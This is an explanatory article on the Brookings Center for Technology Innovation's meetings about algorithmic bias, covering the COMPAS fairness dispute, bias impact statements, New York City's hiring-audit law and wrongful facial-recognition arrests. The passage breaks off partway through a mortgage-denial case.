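# Brookings Center for Technology Innovation meetings on AI, civil rights and algorithmic bias

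## The first roundtables and what they meant by bias (to 2019)

The Brookings Institution is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. Its Center for Technology Innovation, founded in 2010, studies the law, regulation and ethics of new technologies. The Center has long studied algorithmic bias, which occurs when automated decisions about who gets a job, a loan or bail are systematically less favorable to one group of people and no relevant difference between the groups justifies it. Since before 2019, the Center has brought together researchers, company staff, congressional aides and advocates to debate the causes of such bias and what to do about it. The meetings lead to papers and recommendations, which are not binding on Congress, regulators or companies.

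Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist with a doctorate from Northwestern University, has led this work. Her Brookings staff biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*, lists earlier posts at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council and at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, where she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities. She joined Brookings as a fellow in 2016 and was still a fellow during the first meetings, when the founding director, Darrell West, ran the Center. She became its director on July 1, 2020, according to Brookings' announcement.

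The Center has held three kinds of meeting: closed roundtables and public panels in its early work, and later working groups. A roundtable brings invited people together without an audience, which presumably makes it easier for a company engineer to talk about a product's faults. Outsiders learn of it through what the organizers publish later. At a panel, a few speakers talk in front of an audience and usually take questions. In a working group, invited experts discuss one sector, such as health care, for the AI Equity Lab, a project that Turner Lee founded in 2023.

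### The legal terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from US discrimination law. A protected group is a set of people whom that law shields from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability. In *Detecting racial bias in algorithms and machine learning* (2018), Turner Lee identified three statutes relevant to algorithms. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race or sex when they hire, promote or fire. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending.

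Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord turns away Black applicants. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company selected workers by high school diploma and intelligence test score. Those criteria favored white applicants, and the Court found them unrelated to the jobs. A plaintiff can show disparate impact without showing that anyone meant to discriminate, which matters a good deal when the decision comes from a statistical model.

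A proxy is a data point that stands in for a protected trait. A zip code predicts a person's race fairly well where neighborhoods are segregated, and height roughly predicts sex.

### Forty names

Brookings published *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* on May 22, 2019. Turner Lee wrote it with Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton, who headed the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. The paper draws on two roundtables. It gives no exact dates for them, but places them around the adoption of the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018.

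The Center launched the paper with a public panel the same afternoon. According to Brookings, the event opened with remarks by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She argued that people choose an algorithm's inputs and decide what counts as success, which makes algorithms "opinions embedded in math", as Brookings quoted her in a summary of the day.

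An appendix to the paper lists 40 roundtable participants: the three authors, three other Brookings staff and 34 people from outside. The largest group, 14 people, worked for companies that build or use such systems: four at Facebook, two each at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn (which Microsoft owns), and one each at Uber, Walmart, Mastercard and the search company NTENT. Ten came from universities, including several who had done basic research on the subject, such as Jon Kleinberg and Solon Barocas of Cornell and Sharad Goel of Stanford. The nonprofits included Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both work on rights and technology, along with the Future of Privacy Forum, Data and Society, Mozilla, the Wikimedia Foundation and the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. One participant worked in Congress, for Representative Val Demings of Florida.

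None of the long-established civil rights organizations is on the list. The organizers knew of them. Two months before the paper appeared, Turner Lee (2019), in *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, told a House subcommittee that the National Urban League and the Rainbow PUSH Coalition had consistently called out technology companies over their hiring. The organizations may have been invited and declined, since the appendix records only who took part. The federal agencies that enforce the three statutes, judges and public defenders, labor unions, and disability groups were also absent. The closest to a regulator was Julie Brill of Microsoft, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. People who design and study algorithms were well represented, but the people affected by them were represented only by a handful of policy advocates. One of these advocates, Miranda Bogen of Upturn, told companies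 to engage civil society groups, which otherwise "will go to the press and regulators with their complaints".

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were all giving Brookings general, unrestricted support at the time, and Resnick was also a consultant to Facebook. The Brookings paper disclosed both facts, and stated that donations had not influenced the findings and that Resnick's views were his own. Eight of the 40 participants came from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, or ten counting LinkedIn. The paper's examples of bias are rather hard on the donors, including Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the ties are not evidence that anyone softened their criticism. If the money had an effect, it more likely affected the remedies, several of which rely on companies to check themselves.

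The authors also said that the recommendations were theirs alone and did not represent a consensus of the roundtables.

### Bias as an outcome

In her 2018 article, Turner Lee had sorted bias largely by state of mind. Bias was explicit when, for example, an Airbnb host rejected guests because of their race. It was implicit when a developer absorbed a stereotype without noticing, or when a model picked one up from training on other people's behavior. She thought existing law could deal with explicit bias but fell short on implicit bias.

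In their 2019 paper, Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton shifted the emphasis to results, defining bias as outcomes that are "systematically less favorable to individuals within a particular group" where no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. They intended the definition to cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and noted that lawmakers and courts had not designed those categories with AI in mind. The definition is also broader than the law. A college admissions algorithm that screens out rural or low-income applicants could be biased under this definition, although neither group has federal protection.

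Defining bias by outcome lets people identify it without showing that a programmer was prejudiced. But unequal results are not bias under this definition if a "relevant" difference explains them, and the definition does not specify which differences are relevant. Barocas raised this problem at the roundtables. He said that a very accurate model might still produce disparate outcomes, and asked, "This may be unfortunate, but is it fair?"

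Turner Lee thought the level of concern about bias should depend on the stakes. At a public Brookings panel in October 2019, transcribed as *Ways to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Problems*, she called bias a strange area to define, because online systems sort people all the time. An advertiser who had worked out that she liked blue dresses did her little harm beyond leading her to buy too many clothes. She said such cases made up about 80 percent, evidently as a figure of speech, and that the trouble was in the rest, in criminal justice, employment, financial services and health care.

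The paper concentrated on two causes of bias. One is historical human bias, which a model reproduces when it learns from records of prejudiced past decisions. The paper's main example was a recruiting tool at Amazon. Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that a team there had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The engineers trained the tool on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. It learned to mark down any resume containing the word "women's" and to downgrade graduates of women's colleges.

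The other cause is unrepresentative data. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial systems that classify photographed faces as male or female. According to her results, which MIT publicized in February 2018, the software was right 99 percent of the time for white men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was above 20 percent in one product and 34 percent in the other two. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton attributed this largely to the training photographs; by one estimate they cited, most such collections were more than 75 percent male and more than 80 percent white. IBM and Microsoft promised improvements. These error rates are for products from 2018, not the systems on sale now.

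Too much data about a group can also hurt it. The paper cited Georgetown researchers who found African Americans over-represented in the mug-shot collections that police search with facial recognition. A group with more faces in the database has more chances of a false match.

The two causes need different fixes. More photographs of darker-skinned women should make a face classifier work better for them without making it worse for anyone else. But training Amazon's model on more resumes from the same ten years would only have reinforced its bias.

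### Why deleting race or sex may not help

Removing the protected trait from the data, an obvious response to bias, may not stop an algorithm from discriminating. Amazon tried something similar with a hiring tool. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the program to treat the gendered terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had given up on the tool because it could not be sure that the program would not discriminate in other ways.

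The reason is that other data can act as proxies. If men and women tend to write resumes differently or play different sports, a model that never sees an applicant's sex can still infer it from those differences. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton described another case from Amazon, which chose neighborhoods for same-day delivery by the number of subscribers, the distance to a warehouse and the supply of willing drivers. Race was not an input, but the selection still excluded poor, predominantly African American neighborhoods.

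Deleting sex from the data can even create bias. The paper cited research by Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel, who found that women in many jurisdictions reoffend less often than men with otherwise similar records. A risk score that has to ignore sex therefore overstates the danger from women, and judges will detain some women who are no more dangerous than men they release.

An operator who has no data on race or sex cannot easily check whether the results differ by race or sex, but privacy rules may discourage companies from collecting that data. The roundtable participants did not agree on whether modelers should use proxies at all, though they largely agreed that operators should be more open about how they handle sensitive information.

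### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program developed by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in some places consult it when deciding on bail. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe denied. Both sides had data to support their claims, and the dispute became the standard example of how hard it is to define fairness.

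ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of who was arrested for a new offense within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been labeled higher risk (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had been rated low risk (the false negative rate).

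Northpointe looked at the share of people whom COMPAS rates higher risk who go on to reoffend, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. In ProPublica's own tables, it was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. A judge can therefore read a high score in about the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Invented numbers make it easier to see how both can be right. Suppose a tool labels 100 people in each of two groups.

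| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People labeled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of those labeled high risk, how many reoffend | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Of those who do not reoffend, how many had the high-risk label | 24 of 50 (48%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Of those who reoffend, how many had the low-risk label | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

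The tool is even-handed by Northpointe's measure, since a high-risk label is right 60 percent of the time in both groups. But it is badly skewed by ProPublica's, because people who will not reoffend are almost five times as likely to be labeled high-risk in Group A as in Group B. If every high-risk label added 30 days in jail, people who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 14.4 extra days in Group A and 3 in Group B.

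Better programming would not remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The right-hand side is 1 × 0.667 × 0.72 = 0.48 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 0.10 for Group B. If the groups have the same PPV but different p, and the tool makes some false alarms, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups.

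If Group B is given the same error rates as Group A, only 27 percent of the people labeled high-risk in Group B reoffend. If the label instead stays 60 percent accurate for both groups and Group A's false positive rate is lowered to 10 percent, the tool catches 15 percent of Group A's reoffenders and 60 percent of Group B's. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. She also found a significant imbalance at a higher cutoff than the one ProPublica used, which some critics had said was too low.

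Kleinberg, who later sat at the roundtables, had reached a similar result with Mullainathan and Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They worked with average scores instead of a high or low label. They required that a score mean the same thing in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including scoring by a panel of human judges.

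ProPublica's data had a flaw, but correcting it does not vindicate either side. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had made a mistake in assembling their two-year sample, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. The correction changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's case.

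The remaining question is whose perspective to take. Northpointe had said that ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, who know a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. ProPublica replied that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

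Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton did not pick a side. They wrote that somebody needs to establish which error rates should be equal in which situations, and that fairness is a human determination, not a mathematical one. This is sensible, but their definition of bias doesn't settle whether the gap in base rates is a relevant difference, and the whole dispute depends on that. Northpointe took the gap as given in its defense. Turner Lee was more suspicious of it. According to Brookings, she said at the October 2019 panel that an algorithm trained on the records of a "fractured criminal justice system", in which African Americans are over-represented, will over-criminalize them. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap is itself a product of bias. The size of that part can't be determined from the Broward County files, which record arrests and charges but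 not offenses for which nobody was caught.

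## Proposals for audits and legal reform, and the panels that debated them (2019 to 2022)

In their 2019 Brookings paper, Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton wanted Congress to update the law and companies to check their own algorithms. They relied more on the companies.

The paper recommended that Congress clarify how the civil rights statutes apply online, since most of them predate the internet. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules) and safe harbors (legal promises that specified conduct will not count as a violation). One safe harbor would cover companies that collect sensitive data to look for bias, which privacy rules might otherwise discourage. The paper cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which frees websites from liability for what their users do, as a precedent. This precedent is slightly awkward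 because Congress later had to narrow Section 230 to exclude sex trafficking.

The authors also wanted the public to learn how algorithms work, so that people would know when one had treated them unfairly and how to respond.

### The bias impact statement

The paper's main tool for companies was the bias impact statement, a template of about 20 questions for an operator to answer before and while using an algorithm. The template could be tested on Amazon's abandoned resume-scoring program, one of the paper's examples.

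| Question in the template | A plausible answer for Amazon's tool |
|---|---|
| What will the automated decision do? | Give each job applicant one to five stars. |
| Is the training data sufficiently diverse and reliable? | No. It consists of ten years of resumes, most of them from men. |
| Which groups are we worried about? | Women. |
| How will potential bias be detected? | Compare the average scores of men and women. Change "Mary" to "Mark" on a resume and score it again. |
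| What will be the threshold for correcting bias? | The company has to choose one. It might require that women get four stars at least 80 percent as often as men. |

An honest answer about the training data could have stopped the project before anyone wrote much code. The later questions are harder to answer. Swapping names on resumes would not have revealed that the program penalized the word "women's" elsewhere in them. The template also sets no threshold, so a company that wants to pass can choose a low one.

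New York University's AI Now Institute had already proposed an algorithmic impact assessment for government bodies, with several rounds of review, some public. The operator lists possible harms with help from outside experts. If bias seems to have occurred, the people affected receive notice and can comment, and they should have a way to challenge decisions that seem unfair. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton thought this process lacked forethought about the decision to automate. Their statement starts earlier, by asking which decisions need scrutiny and what the operator stands to gain. But it is much weaker after the operator writes down the answers, because it doesn't require the operator to show them to anybody.

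Companies that already worry about bias are the most likely to fill in such a form carefully. The hope was that public recognition and customers' trust would draw in others. Self-reporting is difficult even inside government. State auditors who reviewed New York City's own use of AI pointed out that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

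### What an outside audit found in Allegheny County

The paper also recommended regular audits, preferably by a third party. Its best example was from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the Department of Human Services introduced a program in 2016 that scores children reported to its child welfare office. The score estimates how likely officials are to remove the child from home within two years, or to receive another report of suspected abuse. The county commissioned an independent evaluation and asked other researchers to look for discrimination.

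In 2017 the researchers found uneven error rates across racial and ethnic groups. White children with the highest risk scores were less likely to be removed from their homes than African American children with similar scores. The county drew on the findings when it rebuilt the program, and it put the second version into use in November 2018.

No single family could have discovered this pattern, since it shows up only across many families' records. It could mean that the program overstated the risk to white children, or that officials were quicker to take Black children away at the same level of risk. New software would correct only the program's errors, and the paper does not report whether the gap had closed.

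At a later panel, transcribed in Brookings' *Should the Government Play a Role in Reducing Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Turner Lee recalled that the developer had phoned her after publication to say it had fixed the fault. She credited the good relationship between the county and its supplier. The county had wanted to know about the problem, but auditors can't count on that elsewhere.

### The panels of 2019 and 2020

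After O'Neil spoke at the paper's launch on May 22, 2019, West moderated a discussion among the three authors, so the panel had no outside critic of the remedies. Brookings summarized the case for sandboxes by saying that they let companies experiment "without fear of repercussions", a phrase a civil rights lawyer might well have objected to.

On November 12, 2019, a more varied panel discussed whether bias comes from technical features or from history, a question on which Brookings said experts disagreed. The discussion began with the recent accusation that Apple's new credit card gave men much more credit than women. Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, called this "fundamentally a flaw", according to Rademacher's *Examining Algorithms’ Effects on Online Biases*. He said that learning algorithms pick up characteristics nobody gave them, and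 that many developers don't check for this. Natasha Duarte of the Center for Democracy and Technology put more weight on how the technology is used. She said that police officers often misuse facial recognition, and that a more accurate program would not prevent this.

Barocas pointed out that a person rarely sees an algorithm's aggregate effect. A woman with a low credit limit doesn't know what limits comparable men received. Even better-educated consumers may therefore still struggle to spot bias, which is a good reason to have audits. He also noted that some people wanted to improve these systems and others wanted to ban them. The panelists agreed that solutions were hard to identify.

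The panel of June 19, 2020, met during nationwide protests over racism and policing. Its transcript, Brookings' *Race, Artificial Intelligence, and Systemic Inequalities* (2020), records an argument against ignoring race in the data. Fay Cobb Payton, a professor of information technology at North Carolina State University, and Turner Lee discussed an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past care as a proxy for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need and passed over some who needed the extra care. Rashawn Ray, a sociologist at Brookings and the University of Maryland, concluded that designers have to "center race" in their models.

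Turner Lee had long wanted Congress to update the civil rights statutes for algorithms. Dariely Rodriguez, who directed the Economic Justice Project at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, disagreed, replying that the existing laws already apply, at least in employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, whatever selection method an employer uses. She thought the federal guidelines on hiring tests were outdated, because officials wrote them with physical and educational tests in mind.

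Rodriguez saw enforcement as a larger obstacle. Rejected applicants usually can't know that an algorithm screened them out, so they have no grounds to sue. She wanted government agencies to look for violations themselves, and noted that the Labor Department could already inspect federal contractors' hiring on site. She also said that most employers subject to civil rights law already have to collect data on race and sex. If so, employers have less need of a safe harbor to collect it.

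The panelists had different ideas of a good audit. Payton wanted auditors to ask whom the algorithm had failed, and to listen to those people, in addition to calculating averages. Ray suggested that companies show the absence of bias at the 0.05 significance level, a common standard in academic research. That test would be too easy on small companies, because with few applicants even a large gap between groups may not be statistically significant.

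### Britain's approach and the 2021 stakeholder meeting

On March 12, 2021, Lara Macdonald and Ghazi Ahamat of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation presented its review of algorithms in policing, local government, finance and recruitment. The British government had set up the centre in 2018 as an advisory body. Macdonald and Ahamat wanted public bodies to disclose any algorithm with a significant influence on important decisions about individuals. For private companies, they saw no need for an entirely new set of regulations and preferred to adapt existing ones.

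Britain already had a legal duty that resembles a compulsory bias impact statement. Public bodies must consider whether their actions could discriminate, and they can't hand this duty to a supplier. Ahamat described a case in which South Wales Police failed in this duty when using facial recognition. There was no evidence that the technology discriminated, but the force had not done enough to consider whether it might. British data protection law also explicitly allows organizations to collect sensitive data to monitor for discrimination, much as the 2019 safe harbor proposal would.

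The speakers differed more over how much to expect from better technology. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, who sat on the Centre's board, said that biased data need not produce biased results, because it is usually easier to adjust an algorithm than a human decision-maker. He thought Amazon had been wrong to drop its hiring tool and go back to the people whose bias it had copied. Turner Lee responded to similar optimism about bail and sentencing by saying that the science may be more precise but the politics behind it is not; a more consistent score can still be used in an unfair system. She still opposed bans on facial recognition as a general answer, because companies would keep using the technology, and wanted developers to make it work for everyone.

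Later that year the Center held a meeting whose guests differed from those at the company-heavy roundtables. Brookings' *The U.S. can improve its AI governance strategy by addressing online biases* describes them as leaders of national and local organizations that advocate for disadvantaged groups, but doesn't name them. They did not fully agree on a definition of bias, but agreed that it reflects discrimination in society, poor data and weak privacy protection.

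The article made four recommendations: reassess the civil rights laws, choose uses of AI that need stricter oversight, give the public more say, and take an "anti-racist approach" from design onward. The recommendations still included audits and sandboxes. The anti-racist approach went beyond checking a product for unequal results to include more research money for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, and limits on AI in areas such as policing, where it might repeat existing injustices.

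### The White House Blueprint

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Sorelle Friedler, one of the officials responsible, presented it at Brookings on December 5. The blueprint set out five protections: safe and effective systems, no algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. A technical companion described how to put them into practice, for example by testing a system for disparities between groups before using it. Friedler compared this to product safety, which aims to prevent harm instead of waiting for a lawsuit.

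The panelists in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) welcomed the nonbinding Blueprint but disagreed with the White House about its limits. Harlan Yu, the executive director of Upturn, objected to a disclaimer that seemed to exempt law enforcement and national security. To show why that mattered, Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described how police may use facial recognition to find a suspect and then ask a witness to pick the suspect's photo from a set. Prosecutors rely on the witness at trial, so the defense gets no hearing on the software that identified the suspect.

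Greco was also skeptical of human oversight, because judges take the blame for a bad outcome if they overrode a risk score but have an excuse if they followed it.

Alex Engler of Brookings liked the decision to leave rules to agencies that know their own sectors, but pointed out that nothing happens where an agency isn't interested. An earlier executive order had required agencies to describe their authority over algorithms, and he said that basically all of them except the health department had ignored it. Some agencies also lacked the power to demand companies' data and code, which is a serious gap in any plan for government audits, including the one Rodriguez had proposed.

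### An Energy Star for algorithms

At the panels of 2020, 2021 and 2022, Turner Lee promoted her idea for a rating for algorithms modeled on Energy Star, the federal seal for efficient appliances. She thought of it while shopping for a dishwasher, when she saw a yellow sticker showing how much water and power the machine used. That sticker belongs to EnergyGuide, a separate federal program that requires figures. Energy Star is a voluntary seal for products that meet a standard, so a similar seal for algorithms would require someone to decide how much bias is acceptable.

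Under her plan, companies would provide evidence of how they had tested an algorithm in different settings. Government would set rules where the risks were high, such as on discrimination. Consumers and civil society groups would report whether the product performed as promised. She did not tell the panels whether companies, government or the public would award the rating, or who would check the companies' tests.

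A rating suits a dishwasher, which uses about the same amount of water in any kitchen, better than it suits a hiring program. A program that treats men and women alike among nurses may not do so among truck drivers, and its maker can change it after it is rated. A single grade would also hide which measure of fairness was used. Weller told the 2021 panel that researchers had proposed more than 20, most of them incompatible with one another, and the COMPAS dispute shows that a program can do well on one measure and badly on another. Consumer feedback would help with faults that people can see, such as a phone that doesn't recognize its owner, but not with a job advertisement that they never received. Turner Lee recognized part of the problem and wanted companies to disclose the conditions in which their products work poorly.

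### New York City's audit law

New York City has since tested the audit proposal on a large scale with Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. Employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

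Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the central calculation with an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city set no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit law, though it may be breaking other laws.

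Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, all were women, and 10 advanced. The true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, accounted for missing demographic data, they found that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

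For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the groups is 1, which shows no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's.

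The rules also leave much to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or what evidence to collect. The required audits cover race and sex but not disability or age.

Few employers have published audits or notices under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. According to Gerchick and colleagues, an early search by Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96 percent were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98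 percent use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

The low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law. The law doesn't cover all tracking software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish a company that has no covered tool from one that is hiding one. The favorable ratios are also hard to interpret because companies with bad results may be less likely to publish.

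The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to tell these companies apart. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

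A legal requirement to audit therefore had the same main weakness as the voluntary bias impact statement, because the employer still decides whether to come forward. Allegheny County had opened its records to researchers and acted on what they found. If a company is unwilling to do either, an inspector needs the power to examine its hiring without waiting for it to admit to using an algorithm. Rodriguez had pointed to such a power at the Labor Department in 2020, but the federal government reversed course on this kind of enforcement in 2025.

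## The AI Equity Lab and the argument over what equity requires (2023 and 2024)

Turner Lee said at a public event on December 9, 2024, that the AI Equity Lab began in December 2023 as an idea on the back of a napkin. A couple of years earlier, she had testified before Congress or sat on a commission at least nine times in one year, and she thought she could not be the only person doing this work. She said she knew people across the country who studied unfair AI or saw its effects in their jobs, but that the engineers and officials who discussed it rarely invited them (transcript in Brookings, *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical*, 2024).

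She set up the Lab with Renée Cummings, a professor of practice in data science at the University of Virginia. Cummings calls some training data "traumatized", meaning it records past mistreatment, which a model then carries into new decisions. The two wanted the people who build AI systems to discuss those systems with nurses, teachers, public defenders and the people the systems evaluate.

"We don't lead with AI," Turner Lee told the audience. "We lead with the sector." Hospitals and schools had their own laws, professions and inequalities long before they used AI, so each working group starts from one field and asks what AI changes in it. This differed from the 2019 bias impact statement, which had the same questions for every operator in every industry.

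Brookings dates the AI Equity Lab's launch to 2023 on its page for the December 2024 event, but it announced the Lab on February 29, 2024, in the article *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech*. The dates are consistent if 2023 refers to the plan for the Lab, which Turner Lee (2023) presented on December 4, 2023, in a set of slides titled *The AI Equity Lab*.

The number of experts is less certain. The event page lists "more than 60", but Turner Lee said "more than 100" in her speech at the same event. She also mentioned 70 people at the education workshop alone, and the health care group had more than 20. The higher figure is plausible if it counts everyone who came to a meeting.

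The original plan covered health care, employment, education, housing, criminal justice and voting. Journalism was added later, and in the speech Turner Lee listed experts from that field as well as from education, health care and criminal justice.

### The Hidden Figures Repository

The Lab also promised a public directory of experts whom journalists, officials and other researchers tend to overlook. Turner Lee called it the Hidden Figures Repository, after the book and film about Katherine Johnson and other Black women mathematicians at NASA. Her 2023 slides included a *New York Times* list of the people behind modern AI, published the day before, followed by a slide on women of color in the field.

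According to the slides, the repository was due in winter 2024. Turner Lee still spoke of it in the future tense at the December 2024 event. In June 2026, Brookings described it on the Lab's web page as "newly created" in one paragraph and said in another that it "will be launched", so it had apparently not been published by then. Without a directory, outsiders looking for an expert still depend on whom the organizers know. Turner Lee said she spent a lot of time collecting names from people she met.

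### Three cases, checked

Turner Lee opened the December event with the cases of three people whom she said AI had harmed. Brookings' uncorrected transcript misspells Porcha Woodruff as "Portia Woodroof" and Mary Louis as "Mary Lewis". The cases are real, but some of the details in the speech were wrong or unproven.

Detroit police arrested Woodruff in February 2023 for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest account. The victim had spent time with a woman who seemed to be the gunman's accomplice. Officer LaShauntia Oliver found footage of that woman at a gas station and asked for a facial recognition search, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, but the court found no evidence of how he did it. Another detective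 then put Woodruff's picture in a photo line-up, and the victim chose it.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver realized on seeing her that Woodruff could not be the woman in the footage, but felt unable to ignore a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to the hospital after her release that evening. The charges remained in place until March 7.

Turner Lee said that the match came from a 2015 photo, but the search had produced a different photo, and the 2015 one was used in the line-up. She also called Woodruff one of seven such people in Detroit. According to the ACLU, Woodruff was the third in Detroit and the sixth in the country, and all six were Black. By June 2026 there had been more than a dozen such cases nationally, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

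Woodruff lost her lawsuit on August 5, 2025, when Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver, the remaining defendant. The city had left the case by agreement in November 2024. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown that police lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest. Woodruff's lawyer said they would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

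The ACLU argued in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) that the software had spoiled the line-up. Facial recognition looks for the faces most like the suspect's, so an innocent person it picks out will probably resemble the suspect more than anyone else in the line-up does. A witness who then chooses that person adds little independent evidence. Jerome Greco had described the same sequence at Brookings in 2022. Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology compelling, but could not rule on the argument because Woodruff's side had expressly declined to adopt it. She added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because no court had previously warned officers against relying on the technology in this way.

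A federal judge in Kentucky ruled on a simpler version of the question in November 2026. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match, and let a suit against a detective proceed, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not settle cases in which the police add a line-up, as they did in Detroit.

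In the second case, Turner Lee said that Crystal Marie McDaniels was refused a mortgage more than ten times, that she got one on the sixteenth try, and that an algorithm decided her fate. The original report, The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage Approval Algorithms* (2021), is less definite. McDaniels and her husband, who are Black, applied to a single lender, loanDepot. A loan officer told them that he had submitted their application internally perhaps a dozen to 17 times and that it was refused each time. The stated reason was that she was a contractor, although her white co-workers were also contractors and had mortgages. The lender approved the loan the night before the closing date, after her employer sent several emails.

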